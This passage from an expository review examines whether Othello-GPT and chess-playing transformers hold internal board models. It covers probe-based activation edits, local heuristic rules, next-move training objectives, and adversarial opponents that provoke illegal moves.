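In one of these edits, Baldwin changed A1 from white to black, which should have had no effect on the legal moves. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit accidentally turned B2 black too. The network then gave little probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended. That low probability was consistent with the board that the probe decoded after the edit. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the overlap exists in the network or only in the probe, which may use B2 as a clue to A1.

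To change all the squares together, Baldwin ran the probe backwards. The probe's weights form a matrix W, which turns activations into scores. Given a list s of desired scores for a different board, Baldwin computed the activations

x = W⁺s,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. These activations then replaced everything the network had computed for the latest move up to a given layer. Baldwin did this about 28,000 times, each time putting the board from one game into the middle of another, and measured the probability that the network gave to illegal moves.

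The replacement worked best after the fourth and fifth layers. When Baldwin made it earlier, the decoded board mostly went back to the true one. When Baldwin made it later, the new activations lacked calculations the network needed to find legal moves. This fits a network that first works out the board and then the moves from it. The edit erased everything that the probe does not capture, and the output was not perfect even at the best layers. In a typical example, though, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves.

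Baldwin also edited the network's information about whose turn it is, changing it from White to Black in an early layer. The network rebuilt its board over the next few layers to suit the new turn, but got some squares wrong. In one position it gave high probability to nearly all of Black's legal moves, and equally high probability to two illegal ones. Baldwin traces the two illegal moves to the incorrectly rebuilt board. The network's own calculation produced the wrong squares, although the edit had disturbed that calculation.

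### Edits in chess

Edits to the internal board worked on the Othello network trained on synthetic games, but the same techniques gave poor results on the one trained on games between people. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen therefore trained a chess model on real games. Edits to its internal board, such as removing a pawn, affected its moves.

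Karvonen also edited the activations that hold the model's estimate of the players' skill. In his post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he describes starting games with 20 random moves and letting his larger model continue against Stockfish. Its win rate fell from 70 to 17 per cent, and the edit restored a significant part of the lost strength. The model had probably inferred from the random moves that the players were weak and predicted moves to match. A bad move can therefore come from the model's estimate of the players rather than from a wrong board.

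Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested edits on a larger chess model, a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. They based their score on how much probability the network gave to legal moves after the edit. Edits that used linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

They compared these edits with ones based on sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, in this case 12,288. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for a single concept and so allow cleaner edits, but the autoencoder edits succeeded only 41 per cent of the time. A failed edit therefore may not mean that the network lacks the information, because a different set of directions can more than double the success rate on the same network.

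Davis and colleagues also found that probes read the board most accurately in the later layers, while edits worked best in earlier layers and increasingly damaged the output when made deeper in the network. Baldwin had seen the same pattern in Othello, with the best probe at the sixth layer and the best whole-board edits at the fourth and fifth. If the network has already begun to choose moves by the layer where its board is clearest, an edit there comes too late. This also makes the cause of an illegal move harder to find, because a square that is wrong in a late layer may have been right when the network used it.

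The size of the edit also matters. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) report that edits to a chess model must become smaller as the game gets longer for the output to remain valid.

### Objections to the edit evidence

In the LessWrong post, gjm raised a possible objection to the edits. In most positions the legal moves reveal a good deal about the board, so a probe might be reconstructing the board from the network's list of legal moves. An edit would then change that list directly, and the network's predictions could change to match even if it had no representation of the board.

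Later results make this unlikely. In Baldwin's example, the colour of the disc on A1 had no effect on the legal moves, so it could not be worked out from them. Yet the linear probes are right about almost all discs, including many like this one. Nanda and colleagues also found that, in the first half of the game, the correct board usually appeared at an earlier layer than the correct set of legal moves, which is the wrong order for this explanation. From about move 30, the legal moves increasingly appeared first, so this evidence is weaker for late positions.

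Another worry is that a large edit to the activations in almost any direction may change the output. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes such a case in a different kind of chess transformer, which estimates the value of moves. Edits along a direction for pinned pieces changed the model's output, but control experiments, including one with a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the conclusion that the model was responding to pins specifically. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues compared their edits with no edit, not with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction. Even so, an unrelated edit could hardly produce exactly the legal moves of a chosen board in more than 90 per cent of positions.

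The poor results on the championship version of Othello-GPT are more serious, because this version predicts illegal moves far more often than the synthetic one. The evidence from edits is therefore strongest for the synthetic version, which almost never errs. The chess edits show that networks trained on real games can use an internal board, but not that the championship version does.

The hardest objection is that researchers put the wrong squares into these networks themselves. Their edits show that a wrong square would lead to the expected wrong moves, but not that an unedited network's illegal moves begin with a wrong square. An edit may also be stronger than a natural error, because researchers choose its size and repeat it at each layer to stop the network from restoring the true board. The side effects that Baldwin found are somewhat closer to natural errors, since nobody chose the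 squares that went wrong, but they are single examples and still began with an edit.

The benchmark of 1,000 positions is unsuitable here because it probably contains no illegal predictions, which occur at a rate of one in 10,000. A direct test would start with positions in which the network predicts an illegal move, correct the wrong squares on its board, and check whether the illegal move disappears. Li and colleagues' 3.8 million validation games contain more than 200 million positions, so the synthetic version should predict an illegal move in over 20,000 of them, which would be enough for such a test.

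## The view that local rules stand in for a board model

On the local-rules view, the network has only narrow rules, thousands of them, each about a few particular squares and right most of the time, and the decoded board is their sum. An illegal move then comes from a missing rule or from one that fires when it shouldn't. The comparison with blindfold chess assumes instead that the network works out the position and then applies the rules of Othello to it.

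### Why the network can't replay the game

One argument for this view is that Othello-GPT, a transformer, has too few layers to replay a game move by move and can't easily reuse a board it has already worked out. Beckmann and Queloz point out that when a layer draws on an earlier move, it can use only what the network had computed about that move by the same depth. If the network finishes the board for move 19 in its sixth layer, the calculation for move 20 can't use that board until the seventh layer, which leaves only one more layer.

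To work out which discs the latest move flipped, the network needs to know who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. A component that worked out flips exactly would need its own earlier results, and those are not ready in time. The network has to use partial information instead, and rules that are usually right suit that well. A general rule, such as "look for an enclosed line anywhere on the board", might also take at least as much computation as a separate rule for each place, because the network would still have to run the same check for all 60 squares in one pass.

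Very crude rules recover much of the board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg trained classifiers to predict the content of each square from summaries of the move list that leave out all flips. Always guessing the most common answer is right for about 46 per cent of squares. A classifier given only the move number and the square's position reached 62 per cent. Adding who had placed a disc there and how long ago, which describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

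Garg's linear probe on the network's activations reached 99 per cent, so the network must have information about flips. This isn't evidence against the view that the network uses local rules that approximate flips. Garg notes that a baseline using such rules would score higher than 81 per cent, but did not build one.

### A rule about four squares

In 2024 Lin and colleagues studied how Othello-GPT computes the board from the move list and the legal moves from the board. They looked mainly at its neurons, 2,048 per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations. If the sum is high enough, the neuron fires, adding its own pattern of numbers to the activations. A neuron can therefore carry an "if … then" rule, with the condition in its input weights and the effect in its output weights.

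One neuron in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The four squares form a line running inwards from the edge of the board. The player who just moved is the opponent of the player to move, so any discs captured by A4 count as "yours". The rule is a reasonable guess because a move to A4 must capture something, and with discs on B4 and C4 the capture may well have run along this line.

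But the rule does not depend on who owns the discs. If the move to A4 captured a disc on a diagonal, and B4 and C4 still belong to the player to move, the neuron fires anyway and pushes both squares towards the wrong owner. Lin and colleagues observed such cases. The network still reached the correct state for B4 and C4 because later contributions outweighed the mistake, but it took more layers than usual.

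The decoded state of a square therefore depends on a running total, because each neuron that fires can add to the probe's scores for that square. In an invented example, the rule for A4 adds 2 to B4's score for "yours", and three later rules each add 1 to its score for "mine". The probe then returns "mine", by 3 to 2. If one of the three later rules were missing, the scores would tie, and if two were missing, the probe would wrongly return "yours".

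Lin and colleagues also followed the decoded board from layer to layer in many games. The probability that a square was "yours" often rose in one layer and fell in the next, as one would expect if the network adds up rules that are often but not always right. However, they trained their probe on a single late layer and applied it to all the others, and they say that training a separate probe for each layer might have given somewhat different results.

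Some of the rules are exact, such as the one for empty squares, which needs only the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention output for a played square points almost directly away from the probe's direction for "empty" (an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite). Lin and colleagues traced a similar mechanism and found that the network used it in the 50 games they examined, but they did not check whether the network has other ways of finding empty squares.

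### Rules that pick out legal moves

A move is legal if at least one line of discs makes it legal. A move to G1, for example, is legal if there is an opposing disc on F1 and the player's own disc on E1. Lin and colleagues counted only 1,036 such patterns on the whole board, with 15 to 18 for each square on which a player can move.

Lin and colleagues then looked for neurons that fire when one of a small set of patterns is present, and found 610 that did so almost perfectly over 60,000 boards (an F1 score above 0.99). Neurons for single moves in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns with a score above 0.99, and 90.6 per cent with a score above 0.9. The 1,036 patterns include 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so the neurons may cover a larger share of the useful patterns than these figures suggest.

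Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised its move's probability by an average of 15 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the last layer make the probabilities of the legal moves more equal, which training on random games rewards.

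The network also seems to use cruder cues. It scores illegal squares next to a disc higher than other illegal squares, which fits a rule that favours squares with a neighbouring disc. Every legal move needs such a disc, but having one doesn't make a move legal. Some neurons respond mostly to the move number, perhaps because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in a game and often legal later.

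Lin and colleagues called the result a bag of heuristics. Their best guess was that the network contains only these rules, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. They suggested that the network's rare illegal moves might be unusual cases that the rules handle badly, and left that for later work. They also worried that a network with 25 million parameters is far too large for Othello, because it has room to memorise thousands of rules, while a smaller one might have to find a more general method.

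### Decision trees for single neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of how strongly the neuron will fire. The questions could be about what each square holds, the last move and the discs it flipped. The team fitted the trees on 6,000 games, with at most four questions leading to each prediction.

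In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 per cent). Trees fit neurons in the sixth and seventh layers better than neurons in earlier layers. Singh and colleagues think that the remaining neurons take part in calculations that are spread over many neurons or don't follow rules. The trees' limit of four questions also excludes rules with longer conditions.

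To test whether the trees captured what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Removing the neurons, or fixing each one at its average activation, reduced accuracy sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The rules therefore account for most of what these neurons contribute, and the network depends on that contribution.

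They also removed rules one pattern at a time. For each square they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the first pattern and set those neurons to zero. Then they compared positions in which only that pattern made the move legal with positions in which only the other one did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, where the effect was clearest.

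| After removing the neurons for one pattern | Move legal through that pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| An illegal move entered the top predictions | 0.2% | 0.1% |

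In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after its neurons were removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network also finds legal moves through mechanisms that their trees miss.

As the last row of the table shows, removing a rule often took away much of a legal move's probability but hardly ever let an illegal move overtake a legal one. In one example, the score for D1 (the number that the network converts into a probability) fell from 8.6 to 4.0, while illegal moves stayed at about 2.2. A missing rule for a legal pattern will therefore usually produce an omission, which the illegal-move rate does not count. If local rules cause the illegal predictions, the more likely reason is that a rule fires when it shouldn't, like the rule for A4, or that a rule that normally corrects such a mistake is missing.

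### Legal moves before the board

The rules described so far first compute the board from the move list, then the legal moves from the board. The strongest evidence for rules that skip the board comes from late in the game. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probe had all 64 squares right, and the earliest layer at which the network's top N predictions were all legal, where N is the number of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

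Requiring all 64 squares to be right may be too strict a test, since most moves depend on far fewer. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two looser tests. One required 90 per cent of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make the legal moves legal to be right. The trend was the same in both. So late in the game, the network can rank the legal moves correctly before a probe can recover even the squares that make them legal.

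A simple rule can do well at this stage because most empty squares are legal. If nine of ten empty squares are legal, a network that tracks only which squares are empty will pick a legal one nine times in ten, and a few hints could be enough to identify the illegal one. Nanda and colleagues suggest hints such as whether a square lies on the border or has the player's own discs all around it.

These simpler rules also affect how to interpret wrong squares late in the game, when the decoded board becomes less accurate. Nanda and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in accuracy. The network may not compute the full board because it doesn't need to, in which case a wrong square is often harmless. Or it may be unable to compute the full board reliably, in which case the wrong squares are real failures and the local rules make up for them.

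The network still uses its board model late in the game, since Nanda and colleagues' edits to it worked even after move 30 (0.112 errors per position, against 1.988 without an edit). They propose that the network runs several mechanisms side by side, or that it starts with a rough answer from the simple rules and refines it with the board in later layers. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same behaviour as a possible switch from tracking the board to using rules that take less computation. The success of the edits fits a mixture better than a switch, because a network that had stopped using the board would not have responded to them.

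### Whether rules can add up to a representation

Even if the network always computes a board, a proponent of the local-rules view can say that the board is a by-product. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this objection using a comparison with climate models. A climate model has no variable for the jet stream, the band of strong wind high in the atmosphere, but the jet stream still appears in the model's winds, where a suitable classifier could find it. That would be an odd reason to say the model understands jet streams. Likewise, the board in Othello-GPT might only be a pattern that a probe can find in the combined effect of many rules.

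The main reply is that the way a system computes a state doesn't decide whether the state is a representation. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a standard from recent philosophical work on language models, by which a state represents something if it helps cause the system's behaviour and the system's use of it explains why the behaviour succeeds. The standard doesn't require a tidy calculation. A navigator might estimate a ship's position from a dozen rough rules about speed, currents and landmarks, mark it on a chart and steer by the mark. The mark still represents the ship's position, even if a bad rule puts it in the wrong place.

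Beckmann and Queloz give three reasons to think that Othello-GPT's internal board is more than a by-product. First, a linear probe can read it, which would be surprising if the information were thoroughly tangled. Second, the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so their arrangement resembles the real board. They are cautious about this reason because Li and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same arrangement with probes trained on random projections of the moves. Third, edits to the internal board change the predicted moves.

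Edits alone don't fully answer the climate comparison, because shifting the winds that make up the jet stream would also change a climate model's weather. Othello-GPT differs in that its later layers seem to read the board square by square. Decision trees that split on the contents of squares can predict the activations of many neurons in these layers, and trees given the decoded board did about as well as trees given the true one. A neuron for G1 and a neuron for D1 can therefore both use the same information about F1 or E1.

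This argument would be weaker if the network held several separate versions of the board, each produced by its own rules for its own purpose. To test for this, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the activations after the sixth layer. The probe was right for 99.4 per cent of squares. They then removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was right for 33 per cent, which is chance level with three options. Always giving the most common answer would do better on an ordinary sample, so the figure may be an average of the accuracies for the three possible contents of a square. There seems to be no second linear copy of the board at that layer, although there might be a nonlinear one.

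The way legal moves work in Othello gives another reason to expect a model to represent the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats legality as a property of the whole board, not of any simple local feature of the last move. Given the board, a local rule is enough, since a single line of discs can make a move legal. But the colours of those discs can depend on captures from any stage of the game, so rules that pick out legal moves from a few squares need something that has already summed up the game's history for those squares.

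A transformer trained on Sudoku similarly combines local rules with a represented state. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), the network tracks the current state of the puzzle throughout the solution, and separate components check individual constraints against that state. The network organises the state by the groups of cells to which the rules apply, rather than cell by cell as in Othello.

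The evidence for local rules does count against a stronger claim, that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello in something like their usual form. Beckmann and Queloz offer Othello-GPT as an example of tracking the state of the world without grasping a principle that unifies many cases. The capture rule is a single principle that applies to every square and direction, while the network seems to have hundreds of separate detectors for its consequences.

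### Where the errors should fall

If local rules fill in a board that later layers read, "a rule misfired" and "the board was wrong" can describe the same error. The two views still predict different patterns of errors.

On the misrepresentation view, the errors in a position should be consistent with one another. If the network represents D3 as the wrong colour, that mistake affects every line through D3. All its predictions should then be correct for a single alternative board, and correcting D3 should fix all the errors at once.

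On the local-rules view, errors should instead cluster in positions that share a pattern on a few squares. A faulty rule about A4, B4 and C4 should cause errors whenever those squares have the same contents, regardless of the rest of the board. Rare patterns, such as a long capture along an edge, should cause more errors than common ones because the network has fewer chances to learn them in training. The predictions may also fail to match any single board, for instance if the rule for one line treats D3 as black while the rule for another treats it as white.

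Othello's symmetry allows a further test. Certain rotations and reflections of the board leave the starting position unchanged, so every game has rotated or reflected versions whose legal moves are transformed in the same way. A network with one general capture rule should make the same errors in each version, while a network with separate rules for different places could be right in one corner and wrong in the matching one. The test would show whether one rule or many lie behind the errors, but not whether the network represents the board, since a board representation could also be more accurate for some squares than for others.

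One known cluster of errors occurs after passes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg tested the network on 1,000 random games and found that its top prediction was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06 per cent. After a pass, the rate was 1.33 per cent, more than 20 times as high. That second figure rests on few cases, since there were only 34 illegal predictions in total, but a rise after a pass makes sense because the move list doesn't mark passes. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) that attend only to every other move, which normally separates one player's moves from the other's. A pass breaks this pattern because the same player moves twice in a row.

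Both views can explain these errors, but they imply different illegal moves. If the network has only mistaken whose turn it is, the rest of its board will be correct, and its illegal moves should be legal for the other player. If rules that depend on the alternation of turns have misfired independently, the wrong squares should be scattered, and many of the illegal moves should be legal for neither player. Cao and colleagues' classification could distinguish the two cases because it has a separate class for moves that only the opponent could legally play. They excluded positions with a pass from their count.

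## The view that the model has learned its training games, not the rules

The training-games view compares the network with the games it learned from, rather than with the rules of the game as the misrepresentation and local-rules views do. Legal play is one regularity in those games, alongside popular openings and, where strong players made the moves, good strategy. On this view, the network predicts illegal moves mainly where its training games provide little relevant evidence, and it can do so even when its internal board state is correct.

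### What next-move training rewards

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for sequence models. For N predictions, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log Q(xᵢ | sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the sequence of moves so far, xᵢ is the move that came next in the game, and Q(xᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to that move. The loss is low if the network gave high probabilities to the moves in the games.

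To find the best possible predictions, take every place in the training games where the same sequence s occurs, and let P(x | s) be the share of those places in which x came next. The average loss over them is

−Σₓ P(x | s) log Q(x | s) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The first term, H(P) = −Σₓ P log P, measures how varied the continuations are, and the network can't change it. The second, D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P log(P/Q), is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the distribution of next moves in the training games.

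The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability only if the players in the training games choose uniformly at random. After "C5, C6" in Othello, Black has four legal moves, so the best prediction under random play is 25 per cent for each. If the games came from championships and 80 per cent of players chose D6 here, the best prediction would be 80 per cent for D6, and treating the four moves equally would make the network's predictions less accurate.

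Legal moves may not be exactly equally likely in the synthetic Othello games either. Li and colleagues describe their method as "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", where a leaf is a finished game. Taken literally, this makes every finished game equally likely, so moves that leave more possible games open are more likely. Nobody can count those games in practice, so the method probably drew legal moves at random one by one. Either way, every legal move has a nonzero probability and illegal moves never occur.

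### Why blunders and illegal moves look alike

Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, and players in the training games choose one of three good moves 99.9 per cent of the time. The other 27 legal moves share the remaining 0.1 per cent. A network might predict the good moves perfectly but fail to distinguish the 27 bad moves from 100 illegal ones, and so spread the 0.1 per cent evenly over all 127. This mistake adds only 0.001 × log(127/27), or about 0.0015, to its loss.

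Suppose players choose three good moves about 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and a network that knows every rule predicts 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Its loss rises by about 0.02, more than ten times the increase from confusing blunders with illegal moves. Training on curated games therefore does far more to improve the network's estimates of good moves than to teach it to separate blunders from illegal moves.

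In this example the top prediction is still legal. An illegal move can rank first only where no good move stands out, which is most likely in positions unlike those in the training games.

Balogh and Jelasity trained chess networks to give every legal continuation equal probability, which allows a test of this argument. If ordinary training blurs the difference between bad and illegal moves, the equal-probability target should help on curated games but make little difference on synthetic games, where ordinary training already has nearly the same target.

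The results fit this prediction. On unseen Lichess games, the illegal-move rate fell from 0.15 to 0.02 per cent, and on Stockfish games from 0.23 to 0.09 per cent. On the largest synthetic set it hardly changed (0.14 against 0.15 per cent), and on the two smaller synthetic sets it rose. The games and the size of the network were the same, so much of what the ordinary Lichess network gets wrong on familiar games comes from its training target.

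### Illegal moves have zero probability in every training game

Even on this view, predicting an illegal move after a sequence that occurs in the training games is an error, by the standard of the games as well as by the rules. Every training game is legal, so if a sequence s occurs in the games and x is illegal after it, then P(x | s) = 0, and an exact model of the games would give x no probability.

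Training does little to remove such errors once they are small. If a network puts a total probability of ε on illegal moves and divides the rest correctly, its loss exceeds the minimum by −log(1 − ε), which is about ε. The rate of 0.13 per cent per move worked out from Cao and colleagues' results therefore adds 0.0013 to the loss. At a position with ten equally likely moves, even a perfect network has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. A transformer's last step gives every move a positive probability, so ε can't be exactly zero, but the network's top prediction could still always be legal.

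If the training games don't contain a sequence s, there are no continuations to count, so P(x | s) is undefined. Whether illegal moves after s are errors depends on what "the training games" means.

If this view means that the model memorised the exact games, it can't explain how often Othello-GPT predicts legal moves. There are more legal ten-move Othello sequences than the 20 million synthetic training games, so most positions in a new game follow a sequence that never occurred in them. Othello-GPT's top prediction is still legal 99.99 per cent of the time.

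"Training games" could also mean the kind of play that produced the games. For synthetic games, this standard agrees with the rules, because random legal play can produce every legal sequence of moves and no illegal ones. The two standards differ only for curated games, because strong players' games never reach many legal positions and so don't show how play would continue from them. A critic could reply that a strong player put in such a position would still make a legal move.

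### Too few games or the wrong kind

The championship version of Othello-GPT predicts illegal moves in 5.17 per cent of positions from games like those it trained on, so these are errors even if the model learned its training games rather than the rules. The most likely cause is too little data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on samples of different sizes from Li and colleagues' two sets of games, and tested each model on unseen games of the same kind.

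GPT-2, trained from random weights, had an illegal-move rate of 17.7 per cent after 20,000 championship games and 26.8 per cent after 20,000 synthetic games. The rate fell to 5.6 per cent with the full championship set (about 120,000 games, excluding those held out), but only to 13.6 per cent with 200,000 synthetic games. Only the full synthetic set brought it below 0.1 per cent. All seven models, when trained from random weights, had lower rates with the full championship set (3.6 to 5.7 per cent) than with 200,000 synthetic games (13.6 to 21.2 per cent).

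For the same number of games, then, championship games were better training for predicting legal moves in similar games. Strong players repeat openings and choose among a few good moves, so a network can often find a legal move by predicting a common one. This supports the training-games view, since a low illegal-move rate on familiar games doesn't require full knowledge of the rules. It also means the gap between the two versions of Othello-GPT is poor evidence that a model learns the rules poorly from strategic games.

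### The squares behind a prediction

If each version of Othello-GPT has learned the kind of game it was trained on, its predictions should depend on whatever determines the next move in those games. Li and colleagues' edits to individual squares support this. The synthetic version's top move depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal, while the championship version's top move also depended on many others.

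Li and colleagues show these effects on boards that they call latent saliency maps. They think an experienced player could guess the synthetic version's goal from the maps alone. In the championship version's maps, the squares that affect whether a move is legal usually stand out too.

The maps of the championship version are weaker evidence because they depend on a probe that gets 9.4 per cent of squares wrong, and on a kind of edit that worked poorly on this version in later research. If an edit to one square also disturbs others, many squares would seem to matter even if the model used no strategy. The maps also cover only individual positions, so they don't show how consistent the pattern is. But they suggest that legality still matters to the championship version's predictions, which fits a network that has learned legality along with other regularities.

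### An opening missing from the training games

The simplest form of this view is that the network has memorised sequences of moves. Li and colleagues found evidence against it by training a network without any games opening with C5. The network saw no continuations of C5 in training, so its loss did not directly favour legal moves there, yet its overall illegal-move rate was still only 0.02 per cent. About a quarter of random games open with C5, so even if all its errors fell in those games, the rate in them would be about 0.08 per cent.

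The network must therefore have learned something that carries over to sequences that were not in its training data. The rules of Othello would carry over, but so would looser regularities of random games. The training games still contained C5 as a later move and could reach some of the same boards as the missing games. Othello's four possible first moves are also rotations or reflections of one another, so the missing games differed from the rest in their first move but not in the kind of position they led to. A stricter test would exclude a kind of position, for example by removing every game in which a player captures discs along an edge.

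### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the training games from the rules of Othello by training networks on two games at once. Their networks had the same design as Othello-GPT and learned from 20 million random games of each kind. In one variant of Othello, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line. In another, DelFlank, the discs start in a different arrangement, a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs, and captured discs are removed from the board. The move lists aren't labeled by game.

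When a sequence s is legal in both games, the best prediction is a mixture:

P(x | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) × (1/n_g if x is legal in game g, otherwise 0),

where n_g is the number of legal moves in game g after s, and P(g | s) is the probability that s comes from game g. Suppose that s comes from ordinary Othello with a probability of 90 per cent and from NoMidFlip with a probability of 10 per cent, and that NoMidFlip allows eight moves. A move that is legal only in NoMidFlip should then get 0.1 × 1/8, or 1.25 per cent. An ideal predictor would give probability to a move that breaks the rules of Othello, because some of its training games contain such moves.

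Chawla and colleagues scored the trained networks on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means an exact match with the best possible prediction. Every network scored between 0.983 and 0.997, so they had learned the mixture of games, including how likely each game was.

In networks trained on two games, edits that used a board probe trained on one game worked almost as well on positions from the other, so the two games share most of one board representation. In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, a small set of components in the fourth and fifth layers identifies which game is being played. When Chawla and colleagues switched these components off, the probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9 to 96.4 per cent, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01 to 1.15 per cent. A network can therefore model its training games by representing boards,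 so evidence for the training-games view isn't by itself evidence against an internal board.

The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. DelFlank allows many more moves, so any particular sequence is much rarer in it than in Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal in Othello after five moves, about 19 after ten moves, and at most one beyond move 12. A longer sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Othello, and the best prediction treats it as an Othello game.

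On such sequences, Chawla and colleagues decoded the Othello board from the fifth layer with about 99 per cent accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67 per cent. A third of the squares are therefore wrong by the rules of DelFlank, but a network does not need that board to predict its training games well. Adding a vector for DelFlank in the second layer raised the accuracy from 67.1 to 77.4 per cent, which suggests that the network had suppressed the DelFlank board early on. The probe may account for part of the low accuracy, because Chawla and colleagues trained it on ordinary DelFlank games and then used it on sequences that almost never occur in such games. They also trained each network only once.

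### Opponents that look for illegal replies

Illegal-move rates on ordinary games reveal little about positions that such games don't reach. Balogh and Jelasity therefore set up games that steer the network towards an error. Each of their 24 chess networks played Black against a program that made only legal moves:

1. They took 1,000 different openings of 10 moves from the network's own training games.
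2. After each opening, the program scored every legal move for White and played the one with the highest score.
3. The network replied with its top prediction, and the two took turns until the game ended or the network broke a rule.

They call the attack successful if the network's reply breaks a rule, which includes predicting that the game is over when it isn't.

The strongest version of the program looks one move ahead and plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. A second version plays the move that makes the decoded board as wrong as possible, and a third plays the legal move to which the network gives the lowest probability. As baselines, one opponent plays random legal moves, and another plays the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability, which makes it almost harmless.

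None of the 24 networks was sound, and against most of them, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. The table gives results for the networks trained by ordinary next-move prediction. The last column shows a variant of the strongest attack that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies.

| Training games | Random opponent | Opponent playing the network's top legal move | Opponent maximising total illegal probability |
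|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 500,000 | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic, 2 million | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Synthetic, 10 million | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

The networks trained on the large curated sets look much more robust than the others. Their advantage over the network trained on 10 million synthetic games is surprising, because each of the three predicts legal moves at least 99.7 per cent of the time on ordinary games like those it was trained on.

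The results for the networks trained on synthetic games are hard to explain on the training-games view. Random play can produce any legal sequence, so the program's games were still of the kind these networks learned from. The program succeeded because it could search for the small fraction of sequences on which a network fails, and an average error rate of 0.14 per cent leaves many of them.

The success rates count wrong predictions that the game is over as well as illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million synthetic games, the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and a wrong ending in 50.2 per cent. With 500,000 training games, the figures were 84.2 and 15.3 per cent. More data cut illegal moves by nearly half, but the total fell only from 99.5 to 94.7 per cent.

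On the training-games view, some of the endings counted as errors may be good predictions of how the training games end. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, mostly by resignation or agreed draw and usually right after a blunder, so a network that models them should sometimes predict an early end. When the Lichess network faced the opponent that plays the network's own top legal moves, it wrongly predicted the end in 21.2 per cent of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0 per cent.

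This explanation doesn't fit the other networks, though. The Stockfish games all ended by the rules, yet the network trained on them predicted a wrong ending in 13.6 per cent of games against the same opponent. The Millionbase network did so in 2.9 per cent of games, although 94 per cent of its training games ended early.

### After random openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network looked robust only because its games resembled its training games. They replaced the familiar openings with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, in sequences absent from the training set, and repeated the attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the network trained by ordinary next-move prediction.

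| Opponent's choice of move | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random legal move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least probable legal move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Most errors in the decoded board | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Network's own top legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

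The strongest attack succeeded more than twice as often after 60 random moves as after a familiar opening. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network hasn't learned the abstract rules for how one position leads to the next.

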